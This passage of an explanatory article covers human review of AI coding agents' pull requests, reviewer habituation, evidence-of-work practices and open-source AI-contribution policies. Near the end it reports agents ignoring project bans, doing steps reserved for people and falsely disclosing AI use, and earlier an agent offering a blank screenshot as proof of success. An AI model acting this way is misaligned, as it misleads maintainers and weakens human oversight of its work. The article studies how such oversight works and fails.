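| Median time from opening to review, early against late period | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
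| Reviews of human pull requests that approved, January against June 2025 | 37.8% | 29.1% |

The approval rates look low because most reviews only comment, without approving or requesting changes. Comparing the first and last tenth of reviews gives a larger rise than comparing the two periods because it leaves out the reviews in between. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later period, 28% less often and 20% equally often.

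Inline comments, which a reviewer attaches to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The longer time to review includes the hours a pull request waited before anyone opened it, so it doesn't mean that people read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think that backlogs grew and that reviewers probably spent less time reading, though they didn't measure reading time.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation. They can't rule out the main alternative, that the agents improved, because vendors updated all four agents in the comparison in 2025.

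Approval of human pull requests fell, so reviewers in these projects weren't just becoming more generous to everyone. But the fall isn't evidence for habituation over better agents, because approval of agents' work would rise in either case. Developers may also have given the easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones.

The fall in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than it first seems, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues also found that the people whose approval rate rose most cut their comments most, but some of that link comes from how GitHub works. GitHub lets a reviewer approve without commenting, but it normally requires a comment in a review that neither approves nor requests changes.

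Two other results count more heavily against the idea that agents improved. Reviewers who had worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points. For improvement to explain this, three competing products would have had to improve at about the same rate, although the comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did. An updated agent reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day, so if improvement alone explained the rise, approval should have tracked the date more closely than experience.

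But experience can also make people better at using agents. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. A developer who has learned which bugs an agent can fix, and how to describe them, will get better pull requests from the same agent. Her approval rate would then rise even if she read every line as carefully as before.

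*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analyzed 7,156 pull requests from 2025 and found that acceptance rates were stable for most agents and rose consistently only for Devin. Yet in the reviewer study, approval rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 points, and by only 3.8 for Devin. If better agents explained the rise, approval should probably have risen more for Devin than for Copilot. However, acceptance is a poor measure of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

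Kraishan measured how often projects reverted merged changes (undid them with a new commit) within 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Copilot's rate of 12.5% wasn't reliably different from the human rate. By this measure, approvals of Copilot's work weren't noticeably more often mistaken than approvals of colleagues' work. But Kraishan doesn't report how the rates changed over time, and the measure misses problems that nobody noticed.

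Reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but nobody has shown that they missed more faults. Researchers could test this by comparing how often projects reverted the changes each reviewer approved early on and those they approved later. Both studies used AIDev, so much of the data already exists. If projects reverted the later changes more often, habituation would be a much more convincing explanation.

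Agarwal and colleagues describe the trend they found towards fewer unreviewed merges as the opposite of habituation. This finding is about whether anyone reviewed the code, while the other is about what reviewers did, so both can be true. The researchers also warn that their comparison of independent review for agents and people reverses depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer.

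None of these studies planted a fault in a pull request and counted how many reviewers caught it, as Anthropic did with approval prompts. Reviewers have more information and more time, so it is reasonable to expect them to do better than the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command, but how much better is unknown. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving a second look to long runs of approvals by the same person. Both measures are easy to adopt and make sense whichever explanation is right.

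### Evidence that the change works

If reviewers have little attention to spare, a team can try to make each review easier. The security company Abnormal AI described its approach in *Make Every PR Prove Itself* (August 2026). Its agents open more than 200 pull requests a day. The company found that reviewers could see from a diff what the agent had written but not whether it worked, so they often had to download the branch and run it themselves. It now requires each pull request from its in-house agent system to include evidence of the change running, such as a screenshot, a response from the live service or a line from its log.

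The agent writes a test plan before it writes any code. It then starts what the company calls a testbox, a copy of the service it is changing. The testbox has private databases and connects to shared copies of everything else. In one example, an agent added two time fields to the results that a service returns. It started the service, put four records with known times in the database and requested them a page at a time. Every value matched, and each record appeared once. The reviewer could check those results against the plan instead of working through the code in her head.

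For the delivery-date bug, the evidence might be two screenshots of the same order, one with the wrong date and one with the right date. With these, the reviewer could answer their main question in seconds.

The evidence can also mislead. One of Abnormal AI's agents uploaded a screenshot of a blank page as proof because the server had reported success and the page had the right title. The company's screenshot tool now reports how much of the image differs from its most common colour and what text appeared. Two other components ignored the testbox's settings and connected to the wrong database without raising an error, so the company now records what each testbox contacted. The harness now gathers these facts itself, as it does for a good approval prompt.

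Abnormal AI says agents used over 3,000 testboxes across 64 teams in 30 days, and that half of a recent sample of testboxes started within 112 seconds. At 200 pull requests a day, agents would open about 4,000 in 20 working days, so some pull requests presumably share a testbox or rely on simpler evidence. In the post, which is also a recruiting advertisement, the company doesn't report whether reviewers became faster or caught more faults, or how many bad changes reached customers before and after it introduced testboxes.

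Even perfect evidence would leave two problems. Screenshots of a correct delivery date don't show that the commit also contains the customers' addresses, and a reviewer who trusts the screenshots may spend less time on the list of files. According to the company's planning template, the testboxes also use real cloud credentials, so an agent's code runs with those credentials before a colleague has read it. Holding CI is meant to prevent this. Private databases limit the damage, but a team copying this approach should give its test environment credentials that work nowhere else.

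### When the pull request is already the harm

Reviewing a pull request before merging it protects `main` but can't undo what happened when the pull request was opened. If the agent proposed a fix containing the customers' addresses to a public repository, a reviewer can refuse to merge it, but someone may already have copied the file. OpenAI quickly closed its model's pull request to the NanoGPT contest, but other contestants used the method anyway. If a project automatically runs code from a stranger's pull request with the project's credentials, the code may do its damage before a maintainer reviews it.

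The person who reviews the merge may also have no reason to protect the sender. A reviewer on the same team cares whether the company's data leaks. But when the agent sends a fix to the date library, one of the library's maintainers reviews it, and she wants to know whether the fix is good for the library. She may not recognise a confidential server name in the test data, and she has no duty to look for one. Reviewing the pull request also takes her time, even if she doesn't merge it.

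In these cases, the developer should decide before the pull request opens. She can keep most of the advantages of a review by reading the finished diff before she decides. According to GitHub, Copilot's users can already work this way. For someone else's public project, she has to read the diff on her laptop or in a private repository, because a branch in a public fork is already visible.

### What open-source projects ask of the sender

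Several projects now require the sender to do this. LLVM, an open-source collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model has written before asking anyone else to. They must also label contributions that contain substantial generated content, take full responsibility for them and be able to answer questions about them. The policy covers comments, bug reports and design proposals as well as code.

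LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval, with one exception for a bot that maintains some build files. It also forbids using AI on issues reserved for beginners, because those issues are meant to teach people. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. The main test is whether a change benefits the project enough to justify the work of reviewing it. If a contribution fails this test, maintainers can ask the sender to justify or improve it, and moderators can eventually lock the conversation.

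Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, publishes model policies that its members can adapt. One policy welcomes AI-assisted work if the contributor names the tool, understands every line and answers reviewers personally. It doesn't allow fully autonomous agents to open issues or pull requests. The community says the Linux kernel's policy is very similar, and that CPython, the main implementation of Python, appreciates disclosure but doesn't require it.

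A developer who clicks Allow on `gh pr create` hasn't met either standard. Both require her to understand the change, which takes far longer than the 16 seconds volunteers typically spent on a plain approval prompt.

AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, relies more on obstacles than on promises. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the project's pull request form asks for a test plan, and agents that try to complete it end up running the code. The project now rarely receives pull requests that don't work, but some of the working ones don't fit its plans. Contributors also have to sign a licence agreement in a browser, which is currently difficult for agents. A signed agreement therefore suggests that a person was involved, but it doesn't show that they read the change.

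Projects have good reason not to rely on agents to follow written policies. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on real issues from 49 projects with rules about AI. Agents opened the relevant policy in 12 of the 347 runs where the rule wasn't in a file they load automatically. In projects that ban AI contributions, no agent declined because of the ban in any of the 118 valid runs without extra help. With the text of the ban added to their instructions, only one agent refused, in 3 of 30 runs.

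The researchers then told agents which rule they had broken and asked them to fix it. Agents ran a missing test in at least 90% of cases, but when the project banned the whole contribution, they withdrew it in only 13 of 117 cases. Agents also did steps that projects had reserved for people, and some named the wrong company's model when disclosing AI use or ticked a box saying that no AI was involved. Commits and a written description stood in for the pull request, so nothing reached the real projects. The models now have successors, which may behave better.

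Yang and colleagues conclude that bans and human sign-offs need a control outside the agent, such as a required review or a bot that closes the pull request. Maintainers run those controls, and some work only after the pull request has arrived. The sender's harness can also hold any pull request to another project until the developer has read the diff and the project's policy.
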